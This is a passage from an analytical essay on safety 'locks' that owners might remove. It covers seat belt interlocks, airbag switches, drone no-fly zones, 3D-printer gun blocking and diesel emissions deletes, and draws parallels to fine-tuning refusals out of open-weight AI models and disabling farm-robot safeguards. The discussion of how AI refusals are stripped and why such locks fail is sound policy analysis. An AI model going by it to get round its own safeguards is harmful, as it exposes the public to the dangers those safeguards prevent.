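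Marist Poll cites research that found higher seat belt use in 1974 cars with interlocks than in cars with only reminders or no reminder. But owners hated the interlocks, which could keep a car from starting because of a bag of groceries on the passenger seat. Congress reportedly received more letters about interlocks than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate special prosecutor.

In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. The same act banned businesses from disabling safety equipment but exempted belt interlocks and buzzers, so a garage could legally disconnect them until 2012. Many owners took advantage of this exemption. In Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe*, a writer who drove several 1974 cars can't recall one with a working interlock. Automotive Fleet reported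 in the late 1970s that overall belt use had fallen from 25% to about 20% in three years.

The interlock was a poor candidate for a lock, since it mainly protected the same person it inconvenienced, and it inconvenienced them every time they started the car. Milder measures eventually worked. States passed belt laws, police enforced them, and by the 2020s about nine in ten Americans in front seats wore belts. But this took decades. In the early 2000s, with the federal restriction still in place, the National Academies put US belt use at 75%, compared with 90% to 95% in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries. Many people who died in those years would presumably have lived if the public had tolerated the interlock.

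A less irritating design might have survived. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Only 32% of participants favored an ignition interlock, but about 80% found it acceptable to have a gearshift interlock, which lets the driver start the engine but not drive away. More than 80% favored stronger reminders. People may not tolerate in daily use what they accept in a survey, but the gap between the two kinds of interlock is large.

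### Airbag switches, an authorized unlock

Early airbags inflated hard enough to kill small people sitting close to them. By November 1997 NHTSA had confirmed 87 such deaths, 49 of them children, and estimated that airbags had saved about 2,600 lives. Airbags made most people safer, but a few were in more danger with an airbag than without one, and they could not legally pay a garage to disconnect it.

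NHTSA used its power to make exemptions under Section 30122 to let dealers and repair shops install airbag on-off switches from January 1998. An owner had to read a brochure and certify that someone who used the car belonged to a risk group. The groups included infants who had to ride in front in rear-facing seats, drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the steering wheel, and people with certain medical conditions. NHTSA then sent a letter authorizing the work. The switch needed a key, and a light showed when the airbag was off. The permission covers only vehicles built before September 2015, because newer airbags can adjust to small occupants or switch off for them.

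The switch left the protection in place for everyone else who used the car, and the owner could turn it back on. A robot maker could offer something similar. For example, a grower with a fenced field and no workers in it might apply to turn off the robot's slowing there, with a flashing light on the robot and a record of the change. This would restrict owners less than a permanent lock, but some growers would forget to close the gate after agreeing to the conditions.

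### When stopping 99% of removals is enough

How many removals a lock must prevent depends on how the harm builds up. Every number in the following example is invented.

Suppose 100,000 farm robots are at work, and the owners of one in five would turn off the slowing if it were easy. Suppose also that every thousand robots without it seriously injure two more people a year. With no lock, 20,000 robots would run without slowing and seriously injure 40 more people a year.

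A lock that stops 99% of these removals leaves 200 altered robots, which cause 0.4 extra injuries a year, or one every two and a half years. The owners who get past the lock may be unusually reckless. But even if their robots are five times as dangerous as the average altered robot, they cause two extra injuries a year instead of 40. The extra harm each year is:

number of machines × share of owners who would remove the behavior × share of removals the lock fails to stop × extra harm per altered machine

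The harm shrinks in proportion to the number of removals, so an imperfect lock is still worth a lot.

The toxic-agent refusal is different because one success can be enough. Suppose 500 skilled people try to remove it, all of them would post the altered model online, and the lock gives each a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

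After that, anyone can download the altered model. To keep the chance of any success to 1%, the lock would have to stop about 99.998% of attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent. If nobody knows a method that works, all 500 may fail, but if someone publishes part of a method, the others can build on it. More people can also keep trying for as long as the file exists. But an altered model leads to a poisoning only if someone has the intent, materials and skill to carry it out. The lock may prevent nothing if an equally capable model without the refusal is already available.

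The calculation also changes how many owners would have to remove a behavior to count as "enough." For slowing near people, the maker needs evidence that a sizable share of owners would remove it. Owners have removed other controls at that scale. The EPA estimated from its investigations that owners had removed emissions controls from about 15% of the larger US diesel pickups originally certified with them. For the refusal, the maker needs to show only that a few capable people would try to remove it. That is much easier to show, but showing that the lock would stop all of them is harder.

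### The honest and the determined

Critics often object that locks burden honest people but don't stop those determined to misuse a robot, who find a way around them. A grower who only wants to fit a new camera, for example, has to wait for a dealer.

Defenders of locks can reply that many owners are neither perfectly honest nor very determined. A grower in a hurry might turn off the operator check if it took one tap, but not if it took a weekend and voided the warranty. The EPA lists ordinary reasons for tampering with trucks, such as avoiding maintenance costs, saving fuel and gaining power. People with motives like these are less likely to tamper when it takes more time, effort or money. Amanda Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, writes that supporters of a newer kind of lock are betting that this "friction" will discourage most would-be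 offenders.

This answer works well when the harm comes from many careless people, but poorly when it comes from a few people who intend it, because they are the least likely to give up. A figure such as "99% of removals" can be misleading here, because a lock could stop every impatient grower without stopping any poisoners.

A lock can still help catch the people who get past it. If few owners alter their machines, those who do are easier for the police or an insurer to notice. But police and insurers have to keep looking, and they may lose interest once the problem seems solved.

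### The objection to making violations impossible

In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the law professor Michael Rich examined a stronger kind of control, the "impossibility structure". This is a government measure meant to make a crime practically impossible for everyone, without finding that any particular person is dangerous. An example would be requiring cars that cannot exceed the speed limit, instead of using speed cameras to punish drivers who do.

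Rich takes the benefits of prevention seriously. It spares victims, saves the cost of trials and prisons, and applies to everyone alike, whereas police and prosecutors may choose whom to pursue for bad reasons. It may also strengthen the social norm against the conduct if people come to see it as something that simply isn't done.

One drawback is that a machine often blocks lawful conduct as well as unlawful conduct. Rich would ask how often this happens, which is an empirical question, and how valuable the blocked conduct is. Blocking lawful speech, for example, matters more than blocking the manufacture of a useless chemical. A machine also has to collect information to distinguish lawful from unlawful conduct, and companies or officials may use that information for other purposes.

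Breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when someone speeds to get an injured person to a hospital. A court can excuse the driver afterward, but a speed limiter would prevent the speeding even in an emergency. The grower might likewise need to move the robot quickly past a crowd to let an ambulance through. An emergency override would solve this, but people would also use it when there was no emergency.

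The most distinctive objection to locks is that perfect prevention can protect bad laws. Mildred and Richard Loving overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage by appealing their convictions for breaking it. If the state had made the violation impossible, they would have had no convictions to appeal. When a lock removes an option, people may not notice that it is missing or know whom to blame. DeepSeek's political refusals would have been more troubling if nobody had been able to remove them.

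Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* reports Rich's conclusion that perfect prevention is permissible for strict-liability crimes, which do not depend on the offender's intent, but threatens freedom too much for most other offenses. Rich's concern is that people should be free in their thoughts, even when they are thinking about a crime. Rich does not claim that anyone has a right to commit one.

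Drunk driving is the main test case in Rich's article. It killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, and the rule depends on blood alcohol concentration, which a sensor can measure. In 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that prevents impaired driving, but the agency missed its November 2024 deadline.

A speed cap on the robot resembles this case, because a controller can measure speed without knowing anyone's reasons. The toxic-agent refusal is different, because a poisoner and a worried parent may ask about a pesticide's toxicity in much the same words. The refusal will therefore block some innocent questions, and the maker has to argue that the harm it prevents is serious enough to justify this.

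Rich's definition covers only government mandates. A lock that a company chooses is easier to avoid if competitors sell unlocked products. It is also less publicly accountable, since legislators didn't debate it and voters can't repeal it. But if every maker adopts the same lock, the owner is about as restricted as under a mandate.

### Milder measures

Supporters of locks sometimes compare a lock with doing nothing, when other measures are available. Changing Lanes describes a 1989 crash that killed everyone on board an airliner. The tail fin snapped off because someone had fitted third-party bolts about half as strong as they should have been. Even with such a strong argument for accepting only the maker's parts, aviation regulators let other companies make aircraft parts after approving their designs and production methods.

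The robot's maker could do the same with cameras and brakes by publishing specifications and accepting any part an independent laboratory had approved. This would prevent nearly as many accidents as the parts rule and let the grower choose among suppliers.

For other behaviors, the alternatives to a lock include warnings, training, insurance conditions, inspections and penalties for the harm itself. These work best when the person responsible can be found and the damage is small enough to compensate. Neither condition is likely to hold after someone releases a toxic agent.

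### Driver-attention monitoring

Many cars can steer and brake on a highway while the driver supervises, and a camera or steering-wheel sensor checks that the driver is paying attention. This monitor protects passengers and everyone else on the road as well as the driver. The risk grows with the number of drivers who turn it off. The farm robot's operator check is the same kind of behavior.

Some drivers want to avoid being monitored. In 2018 NHTSA ordered the seller of the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that made a Tesla register hands on the wheel, to stop selling it in the United States. The agency acted against the seller rather than the drivers, and section 30122 likewise restricts businesses rather than owners. But that section would not protect every monitor, since it covers only equipment that meets a federal safety standard, and US carmakers have mostly chosen for themselves how to monitor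 drivers. The European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026.

The company comma.ai has tried to protect driver monitoring without a strict lock. It sells a device that runs openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software for many ordinary cars. Under its safety rules, developers of modified versions must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. Developers who alter the core safety code must keep and pass its full set of tests, and they may not use the openpilot name. If developers break these rules, comma.ai can ban them and their users from its servers.

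A determined owner can remove the monitoring and do without the servers. But most people who install a modified version want a smoother ride or support for another car, and they get these from a small number of developers who have something to lose. If those developers keep the monitoring, so will nearly all their users. That may be enough to limit a harm that grows with the number of altered cars, and it leaves people free to improve everything else.

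In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers learned the timing of a car's attention reminders and did just enough to keep them from escalating. No software lock, however strict, can make drivers pay attention, though a better monitor might.

### Drone no-fly zones

For years DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used software to stop its drones from flying near major airports and other sensitive sites. Pilots with official permission could ask the company to unlock an area. In January 2025 DJI removed these restrictions in the United States. Its app now shows warnings based on Federal Aviation Administration data, and the pilot can dismiss them and take off. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier.

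DJI explained that the old system was a voluntary measure from a time when regulators had few rules for small drones. The FAA had never required it, and most drones now have to broadcast an identification signal that helps the authorities find the pilot. The lock also sometimes made firefighters and police wait for a private company to approve a flight that the government had already authorized.

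Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change and warned that it could have a large effect on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. His worry is sensible, because the lock was most useful for stopping people who didn't know the rules. Someone planning an attack could always have built a drone or bought another brand, but a beginner who lives near a runway and gets a drone as a gift will probably fly it without modifying it.

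Drones also show that an imperfect lock can prevent most of the expected harm even when the worst possible accident is severe. A drone that hits an airliner could kill hundreds of people, but the chance of a collision on any one flight is tiny, and unlocking one drone does not make others more dangerous. The expected harm therefore grows with the number of risky flights, which a lock can reduce even if some owners remove it. DJI had a reasonable case that the law should decide where people may fly. Its case for removing the block near airports altogether was weaker, because it could have kept the block and let authorized pilots unlock it instantly.

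The change still applies to DJI drones already in use. The Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new foreign-made models in December 2025 but did not ground existing ones.

### 3D printers that refuse to make gun parts

In 2026, New York and California passed the first US laws meant to make 3D printers block gun parts. Blocking software would compare each design with a library of known parts and stop the printer from making a close match. The possible victims of printed guns are the public at large.

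The harm from 3D-printed guns is serious, although its size is uncertain. In 2023, police reported to federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes, up from about 1,600 in 2017, according to David Lieb's *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers* (Associated Press, 2026). The federal figures do not show how many came from 3D printers. Moms Demand Action's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement from supporters of the California law, lists recent cases, including one in which police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose.

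It is much less clear that the block would stop the right people. People print guns deliberately, so everyone the block is meant to stop has a reason to get around it. Bill Decker, who chairs a trade association for 3D printing, told Lieb that the group supports the legislation but "it's not going to work," because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. More than three million 3D printers worldwide already lack the block. A teenager acting on impulse might still give up, and in some cases that would save a life.

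Supporters can cite a company that develops shape-matching software, which told Lieb that the technology is mature and ready for this use. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that the real issue is what a part is for, which its shape may not reveal, since a gun barrel resembles a tube and a replica resembles a weapon. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook that might look like a part for converting a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

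Even a small error rate matters when almost every print is harmless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one print in 100,000 is a gun part and the software wrongly blocks one harmless print in 1,000. It would block about 100 harmless prints for every gun part it caught. Checking designs on a remote server would also expose people's private work. Farrar reports a fear that governments or companies could later add political symbols or copyrighted spare parts to the list of blocked designs.

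Neither law has yet forced anyone to change a printer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27, 2026, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. An expert panel will write the standards, and the requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready.

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on September 26, 2026, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) presents it as a response to emerging threats. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), bans the sale of printers without blocking technology, but only if ASTM International, a private standards organization, publishes a standard for that technology. The state's Department of Justice must start checking for one by July 2027. If ASTM has published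 a standard and it shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If ASTM publishes just in time for a July 2027 check and the department takes the full two years, the ban will start in mid-2030. If there is no standard by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect.

The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the June version required the department to publish performance standards and a list of approved printers without waiting for ASTM. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), earlier versions would also have made it a crime to disable the block with intent to make guns. The final law does not include that offense.

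California therefore ended up with a rule much like section 30122. The rule binds the businesses that make and sell printers. An owner who disables the block at home does not violate it, although making a gun with the printer may well be illegal. But the sales ban isn't limited to businesses, so as written it would also cover an owner who removed the block and later sold the printer secondhand.

Other states have considered punishing the person who prints a gun instead of restricting the printer. In the spring of 2026, 3D Printing Industry described a Colorado bill that would make it a crime to manufacture a gun with a 3D printer without a federal license. Such a law doesn't interfere with harmless prints, but the police have to find the gun or its maker before they can enforce it.

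## Engine tuning and emissions defeat devices

Diesel trucks provide unusually good evidence about owners who remove a protection meant for other people. Although federal law forbids it, hundreds of thousands of owners have disabled their trucks' emissions controls, usually with software sold by a small industry. In 2026 the US government began to loosen its enforcement, partly because engine software had been slowing trucks and tractors whose owners had done nothing wrong.

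### What the engine software does

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite fuel. Hotter combustion generally gets more work out of each gallon and leaves less soot, but it also makes more of the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, or NOx. The engine's computer manages this trade-off by controlling how much fuel goes in and when.

The computer also runs equipment that cleans the exhaust. A filter traps soot. In most newer diesels, a pump sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and water, into the exhaust. A catalyst then uses the fluid to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water vapor. Onboard diagnostics monitor the sensors and switch on a warning light when something fails.

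Diesel emissions controls work very well. According to the EPA, a modern diesel pickup emits 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s, and makers more than doubled power over the same period. But the owner has to buy the exhaust fluid, maintain the particulate filter and pay for repairs, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

Tuning means replacing the manufacturer's engine settings. Some owners do it for power or mileage and leave the emissions controls in place, although the EPA found that even this can triple NOx emissions. Others "delete" the controls by removing or disabling the hardware and loading software that lets the engine run without it and keeps the warning light off. The original software normally detects missing parts, so it acts as a lock on the hardware.

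### Two prohibitions and a repair exception

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act bans tampering, which means knowingly removing or disabling an emissions control after the vehicle's sale. It also bans making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to defeat a control, if the person knows or should know that buyers will use it that way. The EPA calls such parts, including software, aftermarket defeat devices. Volkswagen, by contrast, installed its defeat devices at the factory.

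The tampering ban covers owners as well as businesses, but in 2020 a manufacturer or dealer faced up to $48,192 for each act of tampering, while an individual faced up to $4,819. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What general actions does this regulation prohibit?* also counts it as tampering to run an engine without proper urea if the emissions system needs it, so an owner can break the law by failing to add it.

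The same regulation allows people to disable a control to repair the engine or deal with a temporary emergency, if they restore it afterward. This partly answers Michael Rich's worry about rules that nobody can break for a good reason. But the machine may not be built to allow these exceptions, so a farmer may have a legal right to override a control during an emergency and no way to do it.

Since 1974 the EPA has also said that replacing or repairing an emissions part is not tampering if the person has a "reasonable basis" for knowing that emissions won't get worse. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the six examples of a reasonable basis in the agency's November 2020 version of this policy. A person may restore the original configuration, rely on a part maker's statement that its part performs identically, or have test results that show compliance. They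 may also have sound engineering reasons to expect lower emissions, or use a part certified by the EPA or by California.

The policy does not cover onboard diagnostics. Someone who interferes with them may face enforcement even if emissions stay the same. That is sensible, because working diagnostics reveal most other faults, and without them a truck can pollute for years before anyone notices.

In practice, a lawful repair must return the engine to its certified configuration, which is the one the maker described to the EPA to get approval for sale. A mechanic can switch off an emissions control during the repair if it works again when the truck leaves the shop. Legality depends on the truck's final condition, so nobody has to determine the mechanic's intent. A copyright exemption for vehicle repair doesn't change this requirement.

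A robot maker could copy this arrangement by recording which software and model weights it had certified, giving mechanics full access, and having the robot confirm after a repair that it was running the certified versions. This would work for the grower who needs a new camera, but not for the grower who fine-tunes the model on photographs of squash, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The second grower would need the equivalent of an emissions test to show that the altered model still behaves safely. Exhaust tests measure a few gases on a standard driving cycle, but a test of whether a retrained robot will still slow for a crouching child has to cover far more situations, so a pass would give less assurance than a pass on an exhaust test.

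### Counting deleted trucks

The EPA's 2020 study estimates how many owners of larger diesel pickups removed their trucks' emissions controls. For most products, nobody knows how many owners would remove a protection if they could.

Investigators collected sales records from 26 companies that sold defeat devices and looked for products that allowed a full delete. They assumed that each sale meant one deleted truck, because the sellers generally lock each copy of their software to a single vehicle, evidently to make sure every customer pays.

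For some products, the EPA had records only from distributors, who accounted for an unknown share of sales. Its staff assumed the share was 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on how many other shops seemed to carry the product, and scaled up the count. To estimate pollution, they used emissions tests of trucks with their emissions controls removed or disabled where such tests were available, and more cautious figures where they weren't. The tested trucks emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as trucks with working controls.

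The result was 557,478 deleted trucks between 2009 and 2019. Over their remaining lives, the EPA expected them to emit about 570,000 tons of extra NOx, as much as 9.7 million additional compliant trucks would. That comes to about one ton per deleted truck, or the emissions of about 17 compliant trucks. (The rounded totals in the study's summary give 16.) The averages conceal large differences between older and newer models:

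| Main controls and model years | Deleted trucks | Extra NOx per truck (tons) | Equivalent added compliant trucks, per deleted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation and basic catalyst, 2003–2006 | 72,904 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Soot filter added, 2008–2010 | 129,555 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Soot filter and NOx-trapping catalyst, 2007–2012 | 150,954 | 1.1 | 17 |
| Soot filter and exhaust fluid system, 2010 onward | 204,066 | 1.6 | 34 |

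As emissions controls improved, removing them from a truck did more damage. Trucks with exhaust fluid systems were 37% of those with controls removed but accounted for 58% of the extra NOx. Similarly, if a safety behavior prevents nearly all of a serious harm, a small share of owners who remove it can cause most of the harm that remains.

The 15% figure is a rough estimate of the share of trucks originally certified with controls that were later deleted. The EPA divided ten years of estimated deletions by the 3.8 million diesels of this size, from model year 2003 or later, that were registered in the US in 2016. Using only the sales it could confirm, without scaling up, gives 9%. The figure could be too high because some buyers may never have installed the software, and some deleted trucks had probably been scrapped by 2019. It could be too low because the EPA had no sales data for 12 product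 lines it knew about, and it left out every truck whose owner had altered the software but kept the equipment.

The study does not give a national rate of tampering, and the EPA says it has none. The agency chose this class of pickup because tampering seemed especially common there, so applying the 15% to tractors, freight trucks or family cars would be a mistake. It also kept the underlying evidence confidential, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Still, the confirmed sales alone cover more than 350,000 trucks, which shows that a legal ban and a software obstacle had not kept deletions rare.

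About half the deletions happened when the truck was no more than three years old, so many of these owners were probably not dealing with worn-out equipment. They may have wanted more power from the start or been fed up with early faults, but sales records don't show which.

The EPA could count emissions-control deletions only because each one produced an invoice. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can post it for free, and a thousand people can then run the same copy. A download count would show how often people downloaded the file, but not how many used it or what they used it for.

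### Why the EPA went after sellers

Federal enforcement has concentrated on businesses that make, sell or install defeat devices. The 2020 estimate is based on products from 28 manufacturers, with an average of about 20,000 deleted trucks per manufacturer. Stopping one manufacturer can therefore prevent thousands of deletions, while inspecting a private truck prevents or reverses only one. Companies also keep records, although the EPA notes that part of the industry is secretive about its sales.

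States mostly handled enforcement against individual vehicle owners. The EPA cannot delegate enforcement of the federal tampering ban to the states, but many have their own laws against driving or selling a tampered vehicle. State inspectors can reduce demand for defeat devices while the EPA acts against suppliers.

The EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. According to the EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency concluded 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, or about $323,000 per case. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which led to a total of 54 months of incarceration. These figures do not measure how many trucks kept their emissions controls as a result, and the EPA has not published a later count to compare with the 2020 one.

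Action against sellers also does little about products they have already sold. When a company closes, its software keeps running in customers' trucks, much as copies of an open-weight model remain on other people's computers after its developer withdraws it. A state inspector can at least find a truck and order its owner to repair it.

### California's test of "hard enough"

The law also requires manufacturers to make some controls difficult to alter. California must certify a new heavy-duty engine before it can be sold there, and the maker has to show that any adjustable feature affecting emissions resists tampering. The California Air Resources Board's *On-Road Heavy-Duty and Off-Road Compression Ignition Certification Programs* describes the check, in which the maker submits samples and the board tries to defeat them using only ordinary tools.

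"Ordinary" tools include screwdrivers, pliers, hammers, wrenches and any tools the maker supplies with the product. They also include any tool the public can buy in a store or online at the time of certification.

The test gives a practical standard for how strong a lock must be, which discussions of locks often leave vague. The engine only has to resist a person using ordinary tools and whatever they can readily buy. The test also becomes stricter as better tools reach the market, with no change to the rule.

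But the test happens only once, so an engine keeps its certificate even if a company starts selling a suitable tool the following year. The board's examples are also mechanical, such as the idle fuel mixture and a part that controls the turbocharger, but deletions depend mainly on software. If a similar test covered software, any tuning product on public sale would count as an ordinary tool, and many engines would presumably fail.

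A refusal in an open-weight model would also fail the California test, since fine-tuning software is free online and suitable graphics cards are sold to consumers. The speed limit in the farm robot's sealed motor controller might well pass. But the test assumes that owners have to make the change themselves. To suit AI models, it should also cover whether the public can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

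### The 2026 reversal

In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered federal prosecutors to drop criminal tampering charges under the Clean Air Act. The EPA adopted a matching policy in an internal memo that month, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's analysis, *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026). Tampering remained illegal, and the government could still bring civil cases.

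In February the EPA issued guidance on tractors and other off-road diesel machines. Owners may take an engine out of its certified configuration to repair it, provided they restore it before the machine goes back to work. The agency added that manufacturers could no longer cite the Clean Air Act to justify withholding repair tools or software. This removed one of their better excuses for restricting repair, that they were only trying to prevent tampering.

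President Trump signed the "Freedom to Fix" memorandum on June 29. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Lowers the Cost of Living*, he directed the EPA to explain which repairs individuals may make to their own emissions systems, speed up alternatives to California's approval of aftermarket parts, and consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to return their own vehicles to the original configuration. Marquette (2026), in *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars*, quotes the president's explanation that "they were arresting people for fixing their car."

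Two days later the EPA extended its repair guidance to road vehicles. EPA (2026) told manufacturers they must provide, on reasonable terms, the information and tools needed to diagnose and repair emissions systems. The duty does not cover proprietary software code. The agency said its actions "do not change the law," and Arnold & Porter broadly agrees. Returning an engine to its certified configuration had been lawful for decades.

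On the same day, the EPA accepted emissions testing by the Specialty Equipment Market Association, a trade group for aftermarket companies, as proof that a part complies. EPA (2026) complained that California takes 12 to 18 months to approve a part, but a state spokesperson cited by Arnold & Porter put the average at 90 days. A second testing route may well help small companies, but a trade group has an interest in approving its members' products. The EPA kept the power to examine possible violations case by case.

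In early July the president pardoned nine people convicted of emissions offenses. Carscoops' *Trump Pardons 9 Diesel Tuners For Deleting Emissions Controls* describes them as mechanics, shop owners and tuners who, according to prosecutors, had sold or installed products that disabled pollution controls. One recipient's company was fined $10 million in 2024. The president again said the nine had been "fixing their car."

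The word "fix" here covers two very different activities. The memorandum protects owners who restore a truck to its original configuration, which the law already allowed. Most of the people who received pardons had made money by helping customers alter vehicles from their original configuration. Someone can fully support the repair guidance and still think the pardons were a mistake.

Supporters of Mackenzie Spurlock, an Alaska mechanic among the nine, argued that emissions systems are especially troublesome in extreme cold. The EPA's 2020 figures somewhat support this. Estimated deletions were highest in North Dakota, at 26% of newer diesels in the class, and Idaho and Michigan also ranked high. But the rate was 19% in Alabama and 18% in Alaska, so cold weather can't be the main explanation everywhere.

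### Engines that slow down when the fluid runs out

A catalyst that depends on exhaust fluid stops working if the owner doesn't refill the tank. Regulators therefore had manufacturers add software restrictions, known in the rules as inducements. If the fluid is missing or low-quality, or the system appears faulty, the software reduces the engine's power or the vehicle's speed until someone fixes the problem. Truckers call these reductions derates.

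Drivers and farmers complain that the software often reacts to a fault they didn't cause. In August 2025 the EPA said that an empty tank or a failed sensor could limit a vehicle to as little as five miles per hour within hours. A farmer can lose part of a harvest that way, and a truck that its pollution controls have slowed to a crawl on a highway puts other drivers at risk of a crash.

The agency then asked manufacturers to install less restrictive software. Under the revised schedule, Truck Driver News reports, trucks are limited to 25 miles per hour only after roughly four work weeks, and off-road machines run normally for the first 36 hours. Overdrive's *How truck and engine OEs might approach EPA's new DEF-derate guidance* quotes an association of owner-operators saying that the change would help drivers "maintain safe control of their vehicles" while they dealt with faults.

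In February 2026 the EPA demanded failure data from 14 large manufacturers. In March it reported that a preliminary review of warranty claims suggested that faulty sensors caused a significant share of the power cuts. The agency told manufacturers they could remove the sensors that measure the fluid's quality and rely on NOx sensors in the exhaust.

In July the agency went further and proposed replacing these power cuts with warning lights or sounds in new engines, according to Van Ness Feldman. The EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) says that sudden shutdowns caused by fluid system failures would become "a thing of the past." Manufacturers could keep the power cuts through model year 2028 and could still reduce power to protect the engine itself. The EPA also asked whether it should let manufacturers change vehicles already in use. The proposal's advertised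 saving of up to $12 billion comes from a separate provision that shortens emissions warranties, so it is not evidence about the power cuts.

Trucking companies largely welcomed the change, while fuel marketers and truck-stop groups objected, according to Transport Topics' *EPA proposes end to DEF derates to mixed reception*. Many truck stops sell diesel exhaust fluid (DEF), so they too have a financial interest in the outcome.

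The California Air Resources Board (2026) argued that, without power cuts, operators could fill the tank with water, which could raise the engines' NOx emissions about a hundredfold. It also said that the EPA had already relaxed the power cuts substantially in a 2023 rule and was now relying on anecdotes instead of a proper survey. The board estimated that three parts of the wider proposal could together add half a million tons of NOx in California and cause 4,000 premature deaths there by 2050, but those totals do not isolate the effect of ending the power cuts.

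The EPA says its proposal would preserve almost 90% of the NOx reductions it originally expected from the 2023 rule. But the agency did not estimate how many operators would stop using the fluid, so readers can learn little about the power cuts from that figure.

Environmental Defense Fund, NRDC and others' *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) estimates that if 2% of heavy-duty road vehicles ran without diesel exhaust fluid, they would emit an extra 2.4 to 4.3 million tons of NOx by the 2050s and cause 16,200 to 37,300 premature deaths. Total NOx from heavy-duty road vehicles would rise by 21% to 38%. If 20% ran without fluid, there would be 156,000 to 347,000 extra deaths.

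The groups don't claim to know which share is realistic, although the answer matters a great deal. Their figures suggest that owners have only a modest incentive to skip the fluid. A gallon of it costs about $3.50 and treats around 50 gallons of diesel, so it adds about 7 cents to the cost of each gallon of diesel. The owner of a truck that burned 15,000 gallons a year would save about $1,050 by going without. Owners who removed the emissions controls from their pickups often had more to gain, including extra power and freedom from filter repairs.

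A delete requires special software and usually some work on the exhaust, but a driver running without fluid would only have to ignore a light and a 90-second sound. The system would lose almost all its tamper resistance. Running without fluid would remain illegal, and Van Ness Feldman expects state inspections to make drivers deal with the warnings before they can register a vehicle. The proposal would also require software that compensates for fluid of varying quality, which may help with diluted fluid but can't make a catalyst work on plain water. A 2% share seems plausible under these conditions, but 20% would probably require both weak inspections and a widespread belief that nobody enforces the law.

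Fleets were still waiting for the final rule on November 16, 2026, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026), and the EPA had not announced it by early December.

### When the sensor is wrong

The software cuts engine power when a sensor reports bad exhaust fluid. The dispute has mostly been about the power cut, although much of the trouble seems to come from the sensor reading. The reading can't show whether the owner poured in water or the sensor itself failed, so the software treats the owner as having tampered in either case.

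This is unfair to the owner with the failed sensor, and it may also defeat the purpose of the lock. A farmer who loses two days of harvest to a false alarm has a new reason to buy a delete, which removes the working catalyst and filter along with the false alarm. According to Van Ness Feldman, earlier administrations lengthened emissions warranties partly so that owners facing a repair bill would be less inclined to tamper. Nobody seems to have measured how many deletes began with a false alarm.

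Manufacturers can make an emissions lock more accurate and less burdensome for owners without helping people who want to pollute. They can measure the harm more directly, as they do when they replace a fluid-quality sensor with one that detects NOx in the exhaust. They can also give owners a way to clear a fault after a repair, which Deere's settlement with the FTC requires for restarts after an emissions-related shutdown.

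The response can also be slower, because NOx does its damage gradually. In a standard test, the EPA's pickups with deleted emissions controls emitted eight to ten grams per mile, so one of them would have to travel about 100,000 miles to emit a ton. A farmer who drove 300 miles with no working emissions controls would release between five and seven pounds. If only the sensor had failed and fluid was still flowing, the extra pollution might be close to nothing. Slowing a truck to walking pace within hours was out of proportion to that harm. A limit that takes effect after several weeks adds very little pollution and gives an honest owner time to find a mechanic, but it still restricts someone who never intends to buy fluid.

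The farm robot needs different timing for different features. If dust covers the camera that detects people, the robot could injure someone in the next minute, so it should slow or stop at once even though the grower has done nothing wrong. If the robot can't verify that a replacement mudguard came from the maker, it has no safety reason to stop. The operator check falls between these cases. The robot might finish its current row at low speed, then wait for the grower to clean the lens or confirm in some other way that someone is watching.

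## Copy protection and the law against breaking it

Regulators had truck makers lock engine software to protect public health, while film studios and record companies lock their products to protect sales. The studios' and record companies' experience is closer to that of AI developers because their products are files. They found that a file is very hard to keep locked once millions of customers have a copy. They also obtained a US law against breaking such locks, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which applies to the software in tractors and hospital scanners as well as to films.

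### The key is in the living room

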